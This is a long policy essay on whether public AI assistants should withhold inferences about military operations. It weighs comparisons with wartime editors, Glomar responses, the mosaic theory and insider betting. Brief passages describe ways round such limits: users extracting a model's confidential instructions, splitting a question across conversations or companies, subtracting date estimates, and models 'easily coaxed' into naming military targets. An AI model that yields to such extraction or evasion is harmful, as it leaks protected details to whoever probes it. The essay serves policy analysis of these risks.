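Armed forces can use versions of these models that the public can't. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and a version of Grok to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The platform already had Gemini. The Pentagon allows all three models to handle sensitive unclassified data, and ChatGPT Mil is meant to help with work such as planning and logistics. That work may involve the kind of unclassified shipping schedule that the Joint Chiefs treat as critical information, so users may give a military version the same facts that someone else is asking the public version to guess.

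OpenAI also has an agreement to supply models for classified systems. *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three uses OpenAI will not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI later said that its wider principles for national security work also cover this agreement. OpenAI says those principles are meant to keep human judgement and accountability in decisions with serious consequences.

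OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibits commercial customers from automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review, and OpenAI (2026) repeated the point in a statement that Amnesty International published in June. These restrictions cover how customers use the models and don't address whether the public version of ChatGPT should protect a customer's plans.

*Is Claude Too Woke For War?* (Uren, 2026) points out that Anthropic's constitution does not apply to its special-purpose models. Since 2024, Anthropic has also let selected government agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. One use it gave as an example was warning of possible military activity in advance, which it thought could give diplomats time to prevent a conflict. Such warnings would be at least as useful to people living near the target.

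Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted that the military not use the company's models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without a human involved. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. It labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. In late August 2026 a federal judge ruled that these measures were "illegal and baseless", Vincent reports. The ruling came about six months after the Pentagon acted, so another developer might still hesitate to refuse a quieter request about what its public assistant tells people.

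### Requests the public may not hear about

The public does not know whether any government has asked an AI developer to restrict answers about a military operation, though the satellite companies' experience in 2026 makes such a request easy to imagine. Planet's customers would have noticed missing pictures even if the company had said nothing, but someone who gets a vague answer from an assistant can't easily tell whether the model lacks information, is cautious by default or is following a new instruction.

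Companies' reports on government demands may not reveal whether a government has asked for changes to a model's answers. OpenAI has published counts of government requests for users' data, which are different from requests to change answers. Google reports government requests to remove content and lists national security among the reasons, but this system suits existing videos and web pages better than answers a model has not yet written.

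A developer that received a request could disclose it at once, disclose it after the operation or keep it secret. Disclosing it at once might reveal the operation. That reason for secrecy mostly disappears once the operation is over, but it is not known whether any developer would then tell its users about the request.

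## Where does the comparison between an AI assistant and a newspaper break down?

Editors who held back military news worked under conditions that AI companies mostly lack. Few organisations could publish, so a government could reach nearly all of them. The editor knew the secret, could ask an official about it, and could decide once how to handle the whole story. Editors, officials and most readers belonged to the same country, and anyone could read the paper to see whether the editor had kept an agreement to withhold something. An AI assistant answers millions of people in private, usually knows no secret, and may have users on every side of a war.

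### Knowing the secret, and asking about it

An editor who holds back news of a raid knows that the raid is planned. Jeffrey Goldberg, for example, had the Yemen strike times on his phone. An assistant that infers a planned landing from cancelled ferries, postponed surgery and a high tide is only guessing. It can't tell a landing from an exercise, and withholding the guess protects nothing if the ships are loading for an exercise.

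A government could close this gap by telling AI companies its plans, but more people would then know the secret, and engineers would have to store it where the model could use it. Users have repeatedly talked models into revealing confidential instructions, so they could also extract a list of places the model had been told not to discuss.

Editors can also consult someone who knows more than they do. The DSMA Committee describes a case from early 2026 involving Strava, an app for sharing running routes. A journalist found that personnel at sensitive British sites, including Faslane and Northwood, had uploaded their runs, which could lead an adversary to their personal details and their families' social media accounts. The journalist planned to publish everything except the personal details. The committee's Secretary advised against publishing anything that could reveal physical or electronic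 access to the sites. All of the data came from a public app, but a journalist working alone might not have seen which parts would help an intruder. An assistant asked to map the runs around a naval base has no such adviser.

Consultation sometimes fails even inside government. During the same period, a department feared that a documentary about the 2018 Salisbury poisonings would show classified decontamination techniques. It thought its concerns were too sensitive to share with the committee's secretariat, so the secretariat could not advise the producers. The footage turned out to have been online for years. If officials will not confide in a secretariat that includes a retired brigadier, they are unlikely to tell a software company about an imminent raid.

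The comparison also breaks down over the number of decisions. Over ten years the Secretary has received an average of 65 requests for advice per half-year, or two or three a week, so there is time to consider each one. When an editor cuts a paragraph, it is missing from every copy of the paper. An assistant decides again each time someone asks, and the wording, the language or the earlier conversation can change the result. If a model withholds a detail in 99% of conversations and 1,000 people ask for it, about ten will get it. An opponent can also keep asking in new conversations until one produces an answer.

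### Users on both sides

The American wartime code told editors to ask whether information was of value to the enemy, and in 1942 editors knew who the enemy was. An AI assistant may serve users in both Kyiv and Moscow, who would give different answers.

Governments want some military operations publicised. In November 2025, the DSMA Committee discussed Britain's unprecedented publication of defence intelligence about the war in Ukraine. Officials said it countered misinformation, and according to the minutes it also built consensus and trust among allies. A British editor can print these reports on Russian forces and keep quiet about British forces without much difficulty, because the paper is openly British.

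An AI company with customers around the world has a harder choice than a newspaper. If its assistant protects only the operations of the company's own government and its allies, users elsewhere have good reason to see the assistant as serving that government. Protecting everyone's operations equally would have meant holding back inferences about Russia's build-up in February 2022, when Ukrainians living on the invasion route needed them most.

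American technology companies may also be less willing than newspapers to accept such requests from a foreign government. Techdirt suggests that the companies became less cooperative after the Snowden leaks of 2013 because reporting on the leaks exposed their part in surveillance.

### Publication that nobody else can see

Anyone can read a newspaper, but an assistant's answer normally reaches only the person who asked. Officials could read the Chicago Tribune's Midway story on the morning it was printed, but they can't complain about an assistant's answer they never see. Rival editors could read the Tribune too, and an editor is more willing to hold a story after seeing that competitors are holding it. One AI company can't easily check whether another is keeping to an agreement.

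An assistant's private answer does less harm than a newspaper report in one respect, because it informs one person instead of a whole readership. But if that person is the opponent, the answer can be more dangerous than the report. When a newspaper prints the time of a raid, the commanders who planned it also find out and can call it off or change the route. If an assistant gives the time to an air-defence officer, the pilots may fly without knowing that anyone expects them.

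### What an opponent can learn from a refusal

Newspaper readers seldom notice a missing story, because they don't know what information the editor had. But someone who asks an assistant a direct question notices a refusal, and may learn something from it.

Suppose someone asks an assistant on 1,000 evenings whether an attack on a certain port is coming, and on 50 of them (5%) one is. The assistant refuses to answer on 45 of those 50 evenings (90%) and on 95 of the other 950 (10%). Since 45 of the 140 refusals come before an attack, a person who started with a 5% estimate should raise it to about 32% after a refusal. After a normal answer, the estimate should fall to about 0.6%, because only 5 of the 860 normal answers come before an attack.

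An estimate of 32% might persuade a commander to keep air-defence crews awake, even though it does not give the hour of the attack. Asking again and getting a second refusal would raise the estimate to 81% if the two refusals were independent. In practice, a model that refuses a question once tends to refuse it again, so the second refusal would add less.

The calculation assumes the assistant has some reason to refuse more often when an attack is real. A confidential government request would be one such reason, and the assistant's own reasoning could be another. If it refuses whenever it has drawn the conclusion from the ferry notice and the tide table, the refusal reveals that conclusion, and the opponent doesn't have to work it out. An opponent could ask about twenty ports, get nineteen ordinary answers and one refusal, and know which port to watch. But if the assistant refuses only because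 the headlines are full of war, someone who has read them learns nothing new from the refusal, and the 32% figure doesn't apply.

A vaguer answer or a sudden referral to an official website would have the same effect as a refusal if it appeared mainly before real attacks. The assistant can avoid this by being equally likely to give the response whether or not an attack is coming. If it refuses at the same 90% rate across all 1,000 evenings, 45 of its 900 refusals come before an attack, so a refusal leaves the person's estimate at 5%, where it was before they asked.

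American agencies found this remedy decades ago. In the 1970s the CIA secretly tried to recover a sunken Soviet submarine using a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer. Part of the story leaked, and a journalist requested records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people ask for federal documents. According to OGIS (2024), the office at the US National Archives that deals with such requests, confirming that records existed would have officially acknowledged the project. The CIA replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny the existence of the information requested", an answer lawyers still call a Glomar response.

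The Department of Justice's *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986) explains why agencies must be consistent in refusing to confirm or deny that records exist. If an agency truthfully tells nine people that it has no records on the person they asked about, but refuses to confirm or deny anything to a tenth, it has shown that records exist in the tenth case. The CIA made the same point in *Moore v. FBI* (2012), which the Department of Justice cites in its guide to the Freedom of Information Act. The court in *Bassiouni v. CIA* (2004) wrote that when a pattern of responses reveals a secret, "the only way to keep secrets is to maintain silence uniformly".

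Uniform refusal has a serious drawback. In the example, it raises the number of refusals on evenings with no attack from 95 to 855, and some of the refused questions come from residents whom an honest "probably not" would have reassured. Agencies also tend to extend the practice. Wagner's *Controlling Discourse, Foreclosing Recourse* describes the Glomar response as an exceptional national security measure that state and local agencies have also used since 2013. An AI company that began by refusing to predict strike dates could end up refusing to discuss wars in general, because a wider refusal is easier to apply consistently.

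An assistant should change which questions it refuses only in response to public facts, not a government's private warning. If it starts answering once an attack is over or officials have announced it, an opponent learns nothing from the change. But if a company starts refusing questions about one port on the day an official calls, the change can alert an opponent that something is planned there, even if the assistant refuses everyone who asks.

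American law and the British notices differ on when silence should end. According to the Department of Justice, press reports, however widespread, do not end an agency's right to give a Glomar response, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist, but an official acknowledgement can. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), an appeals court held that the agency could no longer refuse to say whether it had an interest in drone strikes, after the president, his counterterrorism adviser and the CIA's director had discussed the strikes in public. This rule makes sense for an agency, because its confirmation would establish that a rumour is true. An assistant that repeats a newspaper's report does not confirm it, so the British test of whether information is already widely available suits it better. An assistant from a company known to run military systems might be an exception, because users could suspect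 that its refusals reflect inside knowledge.

### When one of ten companies answers

A newspaper's silence protects a secret only if other publishers are silent too. Even in the British system, some publishers have openly refused to stay silent. Declassified UK's *Why we refused to comply with the D-Notice Committee* defends the investigative site's decision to name a British special forces officer working with the government of Cameroon. The site argued that the public had an interest in the officer's role there, and said it could not see how the article added to the risk, since Cameroon's High Commission had announced that he had received a medal and a news website had described his work.

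Suppose ten companies run assistants that could each work out where a landing will happen, and each assistant independently has a 90% chance of withholding the location. The chance that all ten withhold it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one reveals it. For a 90% chance that all ten withhold it, each would have to do so about 99% of the time.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem. Several agents can each take a step that affects everyone, and each takes it only if it seems good for the world, but their judgements contain random errors. If the step is in fact harmful and each agent has a probability *p* of mistakenly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one of *N* agents takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With ten agents and a *p* of 0.1, this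 is about 65%. In one of the paper's examples, the harm is as large as the typical error in an agent's estimate of it, and four agents are enough to make the mistake about as likely as not. This happens even though no agent in the model is selfish or biased towards acting, because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues use The Progressive's article on the hydrogen bomb as a historical example. Only four governments are thought to have known the bomb's mechanism before the article appeared, and each had kept it secret. The magazine's staff believed that nuclear secrecy did more harm than the article would.

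The formula assumes the agents decide independently, which AI companies do only in part. They train their models on similar text, their assistants read the same news, and an official might call all of them on the same afternoon. If the ten always decided alike, the chance of complete silence would be 90% instead of 35%. But some companies may not want to hold back at all, as MizarVision showed during the Iran war. If one of the ten is certain to answer, the chance of complete silence is zero.

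An assistant also differs from the paper's agents because its answer goes only to the user who asked. A curious user who tries one assistant has a 10% chance of getting the landing place, while a determined opponent will try all ten in a few minutes and have the full 65% chance. Imperfect restraint therefore limits casual spreading more than it stops a military planner.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position follow a "principle of conformity" and become less willing to act alone. They could share their information and reasoning, although sharing a dangerous fact can itself do harm. If they can't communicate, each can ask what it would believe if it were the only one in favour of acting, which should make it more cautious. In one version of the model, two agents should each act only if the apparent benefit is more than 0.54 times the typical error in their estimates,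 and with four agents the threshold rises to 1. An AI company following this principle would treat other companies' refusals as some evidence that its own assistant is wrong to answer.

That advice can do harm when the information ought to come out. If the ten companies decide independently, and each has a 90% chance of wrongly withholding a warning that residents need, there is still a 65% chance that at least one gives it. Bostrom and colleagues note that a few overcautious agents are unlikely to prevent a good initiative, because somebody else will probably take it. Coordination removes this protection along with the danger that one company will wrongly disclose something. If the companies coordinate by following a government's request, they may all repeat the government's mistake. Such requests can be broad, as the recent withholding of satellite images of Gaza and southern Lebanon shows.

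Open-weight models make complete restraint even less likely. Their developers publish them for anyone to download, so everyone who runs a copy, rather than only ten people, can decide whether to hold back military details. A skilled user can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Geoffrey Dodds, the DSMA Committee's Secretary, told Allison that even Mastodon, a social network spread over many independent servers, would be hard to advise because it has no single point of contact. People running open-weight models are even harder to reach because no one has a list of them.

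However, a downloaded model does not contain current information such as tonight's ferry timetable. Its user has to supply recent news, pictures and ship tracks, or connect the model to a search service, and then judge whether the result is reliable. Restraint by the large public assistants may therefore slow down a hurried or unskilled opponent. It will hinder an intelligence service much less, and states with serious air defences generally have one.

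### The mosaic theory and its limits

An assistant's main contribution is usually to combine public facts, so the case for withholding its answers depends heavily on the mosaic theory. American courts developed the theory in disputes over government records, such as *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), which concerned what the agency had paid its outside lawyers. The appeals court compared pieces of intelligence information to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle.

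American classification rules contain a narrower version of this idea. According to the Department of Justice's guide, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that needs protecting and that the individual items do not reveal. In 1982 a court accepted this reasoning for a compilation of information about Army combat units.

An omission can itself reveal information. When the Brennan Center, a legal institute, sued the State Department, the department argued that an expert could use a gap in an alphabetical list of countries to predict which one was missing. The court accepted the argument in 2017. Anyone who notices that an assistant refuses to discuss one port out of twenty is using the same method.

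David Pozen wrote the first detailed study of the theory. In its abstract, reposted by Resource Connection (2005), he calls the theory "essentially valid" but says that agencies have applied it in ways that are unfalsifiable and open to abuse and overbreadth. An official who wants to withhold a harmless-looking document can say that an enemy might combine it with other information. The official can't identify that information without helping the enemy, and a judge doesn't know how much of it the enemy already has. No evidence could prove the official wrong, so officials can use the same argument to withhold a troop schedule or an embarrassing memo. A former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, interviewed by Defense Media Network, also thought the theory ambiguous enough to justify very broad secrecy.

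American judges rarely examine mosaic claims closely. They accept that any prediction of harm to national security is partly speculative, and one appeals court said in 2003 that judges are in "an extremely poor position to second-guess" the government on such predictions. Pozen wanted courts to examine mosaic claims more strictly.

An AI company can use the theory more narrowly than a government does. The ferry notice and the tide table are public, so the assistant can supply both and withhold only the conclusion that troops will land on Friday. This avoids much of Pozen's objection, because ordinary facts remain available. A sensible test, taken from the classification rule, is whether the combination reveals something that the separate items do not.

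A user can easily get around the narrower version by asking for the ferry times, the hospital notice and the tides in separate conversations, or from separate companies, and then combining them. To prevent that, an assistant would have to treat each item as suspicious, and the company would again be withholding tide tables. The company would also know less than the official in court, who at least knows which secret the document might reveal. Users couldn't count on Pozen's remedy either, because no judge reviews an assistant's refusals.

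AI makes it easier to test the theory that seemingly harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. According to a later opinion by Judge Williams, FBI director William Webster described a test in 1982 called Operation Mosaic, which dealt with seemingly innocuous information released under the Freedom of Information Act. An AI company could run a much larger test by giving a model public material from before many past operations, and from quiet weeks, and checking how often it found the right date and place. If it seldom did, a rule against combining public facts would protect very little. If it often succeeded with one kind of source, such as ship tracks, the company could limit the rule to that source instead of claiming that anything might matter.

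### Leaked plans and delay

The comparison with a newspaper works much better for leaks. If a user uploads a stolen order for tomorrow's attack and asks the assistant to post it online, the assistant has nearly the same choice Goldberg had. It has a specific document in front of it, it can see that the details are unpublished, and posting them could plainly endanger someone. Like an editor, it may not know whether the order is genuine.

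The same reasoning applies if an assistant finds the order on an obscure website while searching for something else, because repeating it in thousands of answers could make it widely known. A company whose models handle military plans under contract has an even clearer duty to keep those plans out of its public product, as any military contractor would.

Delay can also work for an assistant, as a case from outside the battlefield helps to show. The British government accidentally released personal information about many Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. A journalist who knew about it followed the DSMA Secretary's advice not to publish. A judge then granted a super-injunction, which forbids reporting even that the order exists, although the government had asked only for an ordinary injunction. The committee's acting chairman said in November 2025 that the delay had allowed most of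 the people potentially at risk to be moved to safety. He had an interest in defending the secrecy, because he was an official of the Ministry of Defence, which had lost the data. Even so, a good test for a delay, based on his account, is whether someone is using the time to reduce the danger.

The super-injunction also avoided the problem of the informative refusal, because the public could not see that anything was being held back. But this meant people could not object to the restriction, since they didn't know about it. An AI company that disguised its refusals as bland answers would create the same difficulty.

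In one respect, an assistant can manage a delay more easily than a newspaper. It has no edition to fill, and it can decline a question on Thursday and answer it on Saturday. If it can search the news, it can tell when an attack has begun or when officials have announced that the aircraft are back. But it can't tell when a government has cancelled an unannounced operation. In that case no public event would end the delay, so the company would need to set a time limit in advance.

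## What rule could an AI assistant follow?

An AI company could rely on its general policies or adopt a special rule. A leak rule would stop its assistant from spreading unpublished leaked plans. A detail rule would stop the assistant from giving precise, current and actionable detail about military forces. Under a delay rule, the assistant would withhold the same detail, but only until a stated time or event. A date rule would stop the assistant from forecasting when an attack will happen.

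Five requests help to show how these rules differ:

- A resident of a city that may come under attack asks whether to leave.
- A user wants the likeliest date of a strike.
- A reporter pastes in a leaked order and asks whether it looks genuine.
- A user wants to know where a named unit is now and which route it is taking.
- A user sets up an AI agent to watch public feeds, such as flight and ship tracks, and send alerts.

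The detail rule depends on how a company defines "precise", "current" and "actionable". A detail is precise if it is narrow enough to aim at or wait for, such as a stretch of road or an hour of the night. It is current if it is still true or has yet to happen, and actionable if an opponent could act on it in time. "Forces are gathering in the Gulf" is not precise, and a date guessed from diplomatic news is not a detail about forces. But the conclusion that landing ships will reach a certain beach at dawn on Friday meets all three conditions, even if the assistant inferred it from ferry notices and tide tables.

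### What an answer adds

After the attacks of September 2001, some American agencies took maps and pictures of sensitive sites offline. Two agencies then asked RAND, a research organisation, how much such material would help an attacker. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) describes the test RAND devised. Officials first ask whether the information would help someone choose a target or plan an attack on it. If it would, they ask whether an attacker could easily get it elsewhere, including by visiting the site. They consider restricting the information only if it is both useful to an attacker and hard to find elsewhere, and they then weigh the security gained against the harm to its other users.

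The researchers tried the test on 629 federal datasets that seemed especially likely to contain sensitive information. Fewer than 6% seemed useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1%, or at most six datasets, seemed both useful and unique, and none contained anything essential to an attacker. These figures are strikingly low for a sample that favoured risky material, though they depend on the researchers' own judgement of what attackers need. RAND did not rule out the aggregation effect, but thought officials should identify how an attacker might use the combined pieces before restricting any of them.

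The question about other sources comes close to measuring an answer's counterfactual contribution, which is what it adds beyond what the asker could have learned anyway with similar resources. An assistant has to count time among those resources, because a fact that takes an analyst two days to assemble is not really available to an air-defence crew with two hours to prepare.

RAND also found that facts for choosing a target were abundant, while the detailed, timely facts needed to plan an attack were scarce. The same is true of military operations, since anyone can find al-Udeid on a map but few people know where a mobile missile battery is tonight. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because RAND's attackers could switch to another target or weapon if they lacked information, whereas a crew defending a city cannot choose which raid it will face. The hour of the raid may therefore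 matter more to that crew than any single map mattered to a terrorist.

By this test, the assistant should answer the resident, because a broad assessment of the danger may save a life and gives an opponent little information that is not in the news. The assistant should normally withhold the named unit's position and route unless officials have released them or major news outlets have reported them. Those details are useful to an opponent and usually hard to find, and few other people need them urgently.

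Whether an assistant should withhold a likely strike date is less clear. A correct date would be very useful to an opponent, but a forecast made from news reports may add little to those reports. Suppose the news already justifies a 5% chance of attack on each of the next 14 nights, and the assistant raises its estimate for one of them to 8%. An air-defence crew would still need to stay alert on the other 13.

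If a reporter shares a leaked military order with an AI assistant, a summary tells the reporter nothing new, but an opinion on whether the order is genuine might. A foreign agent who had bought the same document would want that opinion too. The opinion is of limited use because the assistant hasn't seen the real plans and can judge only whether the order looks plausible, which a good forgery would as well.

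The value of the alerts depends on what the agent watches. An agent that passes on official warnings and airspace closures saves a family from checking several websites, but one that reports each time refuelling aircraft leave a particular base lets one person keep a round-the-clock watch that used to require several people.

### How each rule handles the requests

| Request | No special rule | Leak rule | Detail rule | Delay rule | Date rule |
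|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should I leave the city? | Full answer | Full answer | Full answer, without positions of units | As under the detail rule | The danger, but not when it is greatest |
| Likeliest strike date | A date, with caveats | A date, unless it comes from a leak | A date, if it comes from general news | As under the detail rule | No date |
| Is this leaked order genuine? | An opinion | An opinion, but no help in spreading the order | An opinion, but no missing places or times | As under the detail rule, with full analysis later | An opinion, but no predicted date |
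| A unit's position and route | Best estimate | Best estimate, unless it comes from a leak | Withheld | Withheld now, available later | Best estimate |
| Alerts from public feeds | All alerts | All except leaks | Official warnings, but no movements of units | Official warnings at once, movements later | Movements, but no predicted dates |

Residents, reporters and researchers get the most help if assistants follow no special rule, and officials have no list of forbidden subjects to lengthen later. But this leaves hard cases to each model's judgement, and models differ. The testing company Vals AI asked commercial models to identify military targets, and about half did so immediately (Terrill, 2026, *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*). So the same user might get a unit's position from one assistant and a refusal from another, with no explanation from either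 company.

The leak rule protects the information most likely to be right, since a real order is better evidence than any inference. The reporter loses little, because the assistant can still translate the order, explain its abbreviations and look for inconsistencies. When checking the order, the assistant should avoid putting a distinctive sentence from it into a search engine, because that would send part of the secret to another company. Someone could try to get round the rule by posting the order on an obscure website and calling it public, but the British test of whether information is widely available would stop most such attempts. The rule doesn't restrict inference, where AI contributes most.

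The detail rule covers both leaks and inferences, so it protects soldiers and aircrews better than the leak rule does. But it also denies answers to more harmless users, such as a father who asks where his daughter's ship is tonight. It is also easier to evade, because a user can split a question into innocent parts or try another company's assistant. A company should decide whether to refuse based on the type of question, before the model works out an answer, so that a refusal reveals nothing.

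Under the delay rule, the father could learn later where the ship had been. The company would have to set a different delay for each kind of detail. A raid's flight path might be safe to discuss once the aircraft had returned, while a missile battery's position stays sensitive until the crew moves it. A 48-hour delay would make the agent's alerts on troop movements nearly useless for an ambush but still useful to a historian. However, a user could work out a unit's habits from many old positions, as someone could have done with the radar aircraft that crews kept parking in the same place. The company could extend the delay for repeated requests about one unit.

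Delaying a forecast cannot help, because a forecast is worthless after the event. A delay also should not apply to evidence of what a strike has already hit, unless that evidence would help someone aim the next strike. The investigators of the school bombing in Minab needed pictures while governments were still disputing who was responsible.

The date rule is the simplest to explain, and it would have prevented the four chatbots' confident guesses about Iran. But it protects little if the forecasts are poor, and it still lets the assistant give a unit's position. Users could also get round it by subtracting one estimate from another. If an assistant puts the chance of an attack at 25% by 28 February and 40% by 7 March, the chance for the week between is 15%. A user who asked about every day in turn could recover a full forecast of dates. A company could prevent this by allowing estimates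 only for periods of at least a week or two, however the user phrases the question. That would lose very little accuracy at present.

### Whose forces the rule protects

A rule that treated all sides equally would protect a Russian unit as much as a Ukrainian one. The company would not have to decide which side deserved to win, and anyone could test the rule's fairness by changing the country in a question and comparing the answers. Equal treatment is also fair to the people at risk, since a conscript in a truck has usually had no say in the war.

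The argument against treating both sides equally is that they use secrecy for different purposes. An invader needs surprise to seize a city whose defenders need warning, so a rule that shields both sides' plans may look neutral and still help the attacker more. American companies also have legal reasons to treat forces differently, because the Espionage Act protects American forces in particular and the US government has punished foreign firms for publishing those forces' positions.

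The detail rule avoids much of this conflict because it lets an assistant discuss any side's military build-up in broad terms. In February 2022, an assistant following it could have told Ukrainians that Russian troops were massing, that an invasion looked likely and which border regions were most exposed. The assistant would have withheld only details such as the current position of a particular battery.

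Withholding these details would have done more harm once the invasion began. A driver leaving Kyiv needed to know whether there were Russian tanks on the road ahead. An assistant could tell the driver that the road was dangerous without naming a unit or tracking its progress, but even this would reveal something about where the tanks were. Ukraine's government might reasonably want a service that collected much more precise reports of Russian movements. It could run one itself, under its own law, and a global company would not need to provide the same service to every army's opponents.

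Protecting every country's forces equally is therefore the better starting point for an assistant that anyone can use. If a law forces the company to protect one country's forces more than another's, the company can tell users so. If it doesn't, users will have to discover the difference themselves and may reasonably suspect there are others.

### Operations that may be unlawful

A rule that keeps every military operation secret will sometimes conceal a crime. Under the Tshwane Principles, governments should never withhold information about violations of human rights or humanitarian law, according to an overview by the Open Society Justice Initiative. It would be odd for an AI company to keep such information secret when the government has no right to do so.

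Supporters of a rule with no exception for unlawful operations can point out that editors had no time to settle whether the Venezuela raid was legal. An assistant has even less time and much less information. With such an exception, every user who wanted a unit's position would have a reason to claim that the operation was unlawful. The developer's politics could easily influence which claims its assistant accepted. Most of the people endangered by disclosure would be soldiers who had not made the decision to launch the operation.

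International law has separate rules for whether a state may go to war and how its forces may fight, which offers a way to divide these cases. Lawyers often disagree about whether a raid needed the consent of Congress or the UN Security Council. An assistant can explain their arguments without deciding who is right, and a reporter can publish them without giving the hour of the raid. By contrast, an order to shoot prisoners is plainly unlawful no matter who started the war.

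An assistant should give a reporter who has such an order as much help as it can, including help showing which passages break the law. Details the assistant would usually withhold under the detail rule may be essential here. If the order names the prison and the hour, withholding them could prevent lawyers or aid workers from intervening. The exception should depend on what the document shows, so a user cannot invoke it simply by calling a war illegal.

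The document might be a forgery meant to trick the assistant into revealing where a unit is, so the assistant should help with the evidence the user has brought but not add the unit's latest position. This would sometimes deprive a rescuer of a useful fact. But rescuers can usually turn to other sources, and without this limit a forger could easily get around the rule.

### When residents need a warning

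The resident's claim is stronger than any other user's, because a delayed answer may come too late. RAND similarly argued that people who live or work near ordinary hazards, such as chemical plants and gas pipelines, need to know where those hazards are so that they can keep away. An air base in wartime is also a hazard to people nearby, who did not choose the war.

Most of what a resident needs to know does not depend on secret details. An assistant can explain which nearby sites attackers have hit before, what the authorities and embassies advise, where the shelters are and which roads are open. It can also estimate roughly how likely an attack is in the next week or two. For someone with a cousin in the countryside and a free week, even a small chance may be reason to leave.

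For other residents, the date matters much more. Suppose there is a 70% chance of an attack within 14 nights. A family that knows only this must sleep elsewhere for up to 14 nights to be safe. If it knew the date, it would need to leave for only one night. A shop worker who would lose their job by leaving for two weeks could manage one night, and so could a nurse or someone caring for an elderly parent. Broad warnings therefore work best for people with money and time, which is a serious objection to any rule that withholds dates.

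The opposing argument is that an assistant can't tell whether someone who claims to be a nurse is really an air-defence officer. If it reliably told residents which night to leave, the attackers' opponents would learn the date too, and the attackers might discover the leak and choose another night. False alarms can also harm families, who may spend savings they need later or flee along a road that is more dangerous than their home.

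At present this conflict arises less often than it seems, because assistants cannot reliably predict whether an attack will come on a given night. An honest assistant would have to tell the nurse that nobody outside the planning staff is likely to know. The choice is harder when the assistant has unusually good evidence, such as a leaked order that names the nurse's district. Telling the nurse that the district was safe would then be indefensible. The assistant could withhold details of the aircraft and their route but still advise the nurse to leave at once. This advice would give an opponent some help, and the company would have to accept that.

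An assistant should give cautious advice whenever public conditions justify it, including on the many nights when no attack comes. Its advice to leave would then stand out less, and reveal less, on the one night when it had better evidence of an attack.

### Bets on military operations

Prediction markets give people with no military purpose a reason to want strike dates, and may tempt insiders to reveal them. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, Gannon Ken Van Dyke, the soldier charged over bets on the Maduro raid, opened a Polymarket account about a week before the raid. Prosecutors allege that he staked about $33,034 on outcomes such as American forces being in Venezuela by 31 January, and made about $409,881 in profit. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty.

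Other cases may be larger. In August, NEWSru.co.il's *WSJ* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that federal authorities were preparing to charge another serviceman, apparently not the same one, believed to have made over $1 million betting on American action against Iran and Venezuela. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* gives one firm's estimate of suspected insider winnings from the Iran war alone.

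To find suspicious accounts, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective searched settled markets across Polymarket's international platform for people who had bet at least $2,500 within an hour on an outcome with odds of 35% or less. Gillison (2026), in *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*, reports that 152 exceptionally successful accounts had made $8 million from military and defence bets, with an average win rate of 97.2%.

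That win rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers selected the accounts partly for their success. If 1,000 people each open an account and make one bet with a 20% chance of winning, about 200 will have a perfect record. The group acknowledges that luck could explain some of the results. Its method also misses some suspects, including Van Dyke, who built up his bets more slowly.

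The evidence that other traders copy these bets matters more for AI assistants. Hours before the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, one of the suspicious accounts bet on military action. An automated trader then bet $200,000 on the same outcome, and a wealthy trader bet $100,000. David Szakonyi, one of the group's founders, told Gillison it would be "naive to think" that foreign intelligence agencies were not watching. If software can already spot a likely insider and place a bet, an AI agent could spot one and warn an army.

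The Pentagon shares this concern. In October 2026 it banned its personnel from betting on military operations with nonpublic information, classified or not, according to CBS News' *Hegseth bans DoD personnel from using nonpublic info to bet*. *Pentagon cautions personnel against betting using insider information* (Stassis, 2026) reports Pete Hegseth's warning that hostile intelligence services can use troops' bets to anticipate movements, targets and timing. The warning does not establish that an enemy has detected a particular raid this way.

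On 4 December 2026 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission approved a rule on bets about war and several other subjects, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The rule does not ban such bets automatically. But the commission expects to find that bets settling directly on war are contrary to the public interest in the "overwhelming majority of cases", according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026).

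The rule will take effect 60 days after official publication. A review can last 90 days, and if the commission hasn't issued an order by then, the market can keep offering the bet. Many operations would be over before a review finished. In September, *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets* (Shaw, 2026) had already accused industry-friendly regulators of creating red tape for themselves. The rule may also do little about bets placed on platforms abroad, so AI companies can't assume that regulators will soon remove the problem.

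A strict date rule would stop the assistant from answering residents, aid workers and voters, who greatly outnumber the insiders. Betting is one argument for the rule, because a gambler who gets a strike date from an assistant does not use it to escape danger, and the bet may strengthen a signal that an opponent can see. But the market price is public, and some residents may find it a useful warning. Refusing to quote it would keep very little from an opponent who can open the website.

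RAND's test gives a better dividing line. An assistant adds almost nothing by quoting a market price, but it could add a great deal by watching thousands of accounts, picking out those that seem to belong to soldiers and sending an alert within minutes. The company could treat such alerts as spreading leaks and delay them until the bet has settled. Researchers could still investigate corruption using settled markets, as the Anti-Corruption Data Collective did.

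### Requests from governments

An official who knows about a raid can tell a company something its assistant could not work out, such as which of two leaked orders is genuine. If a government's request to withhold details could prevent a helicopter crew from flying into an ambush, a policy of ignoring all governments would be hard to defend. British editors have taken government advice on what to withhold for over a century without giving up their right to publish.

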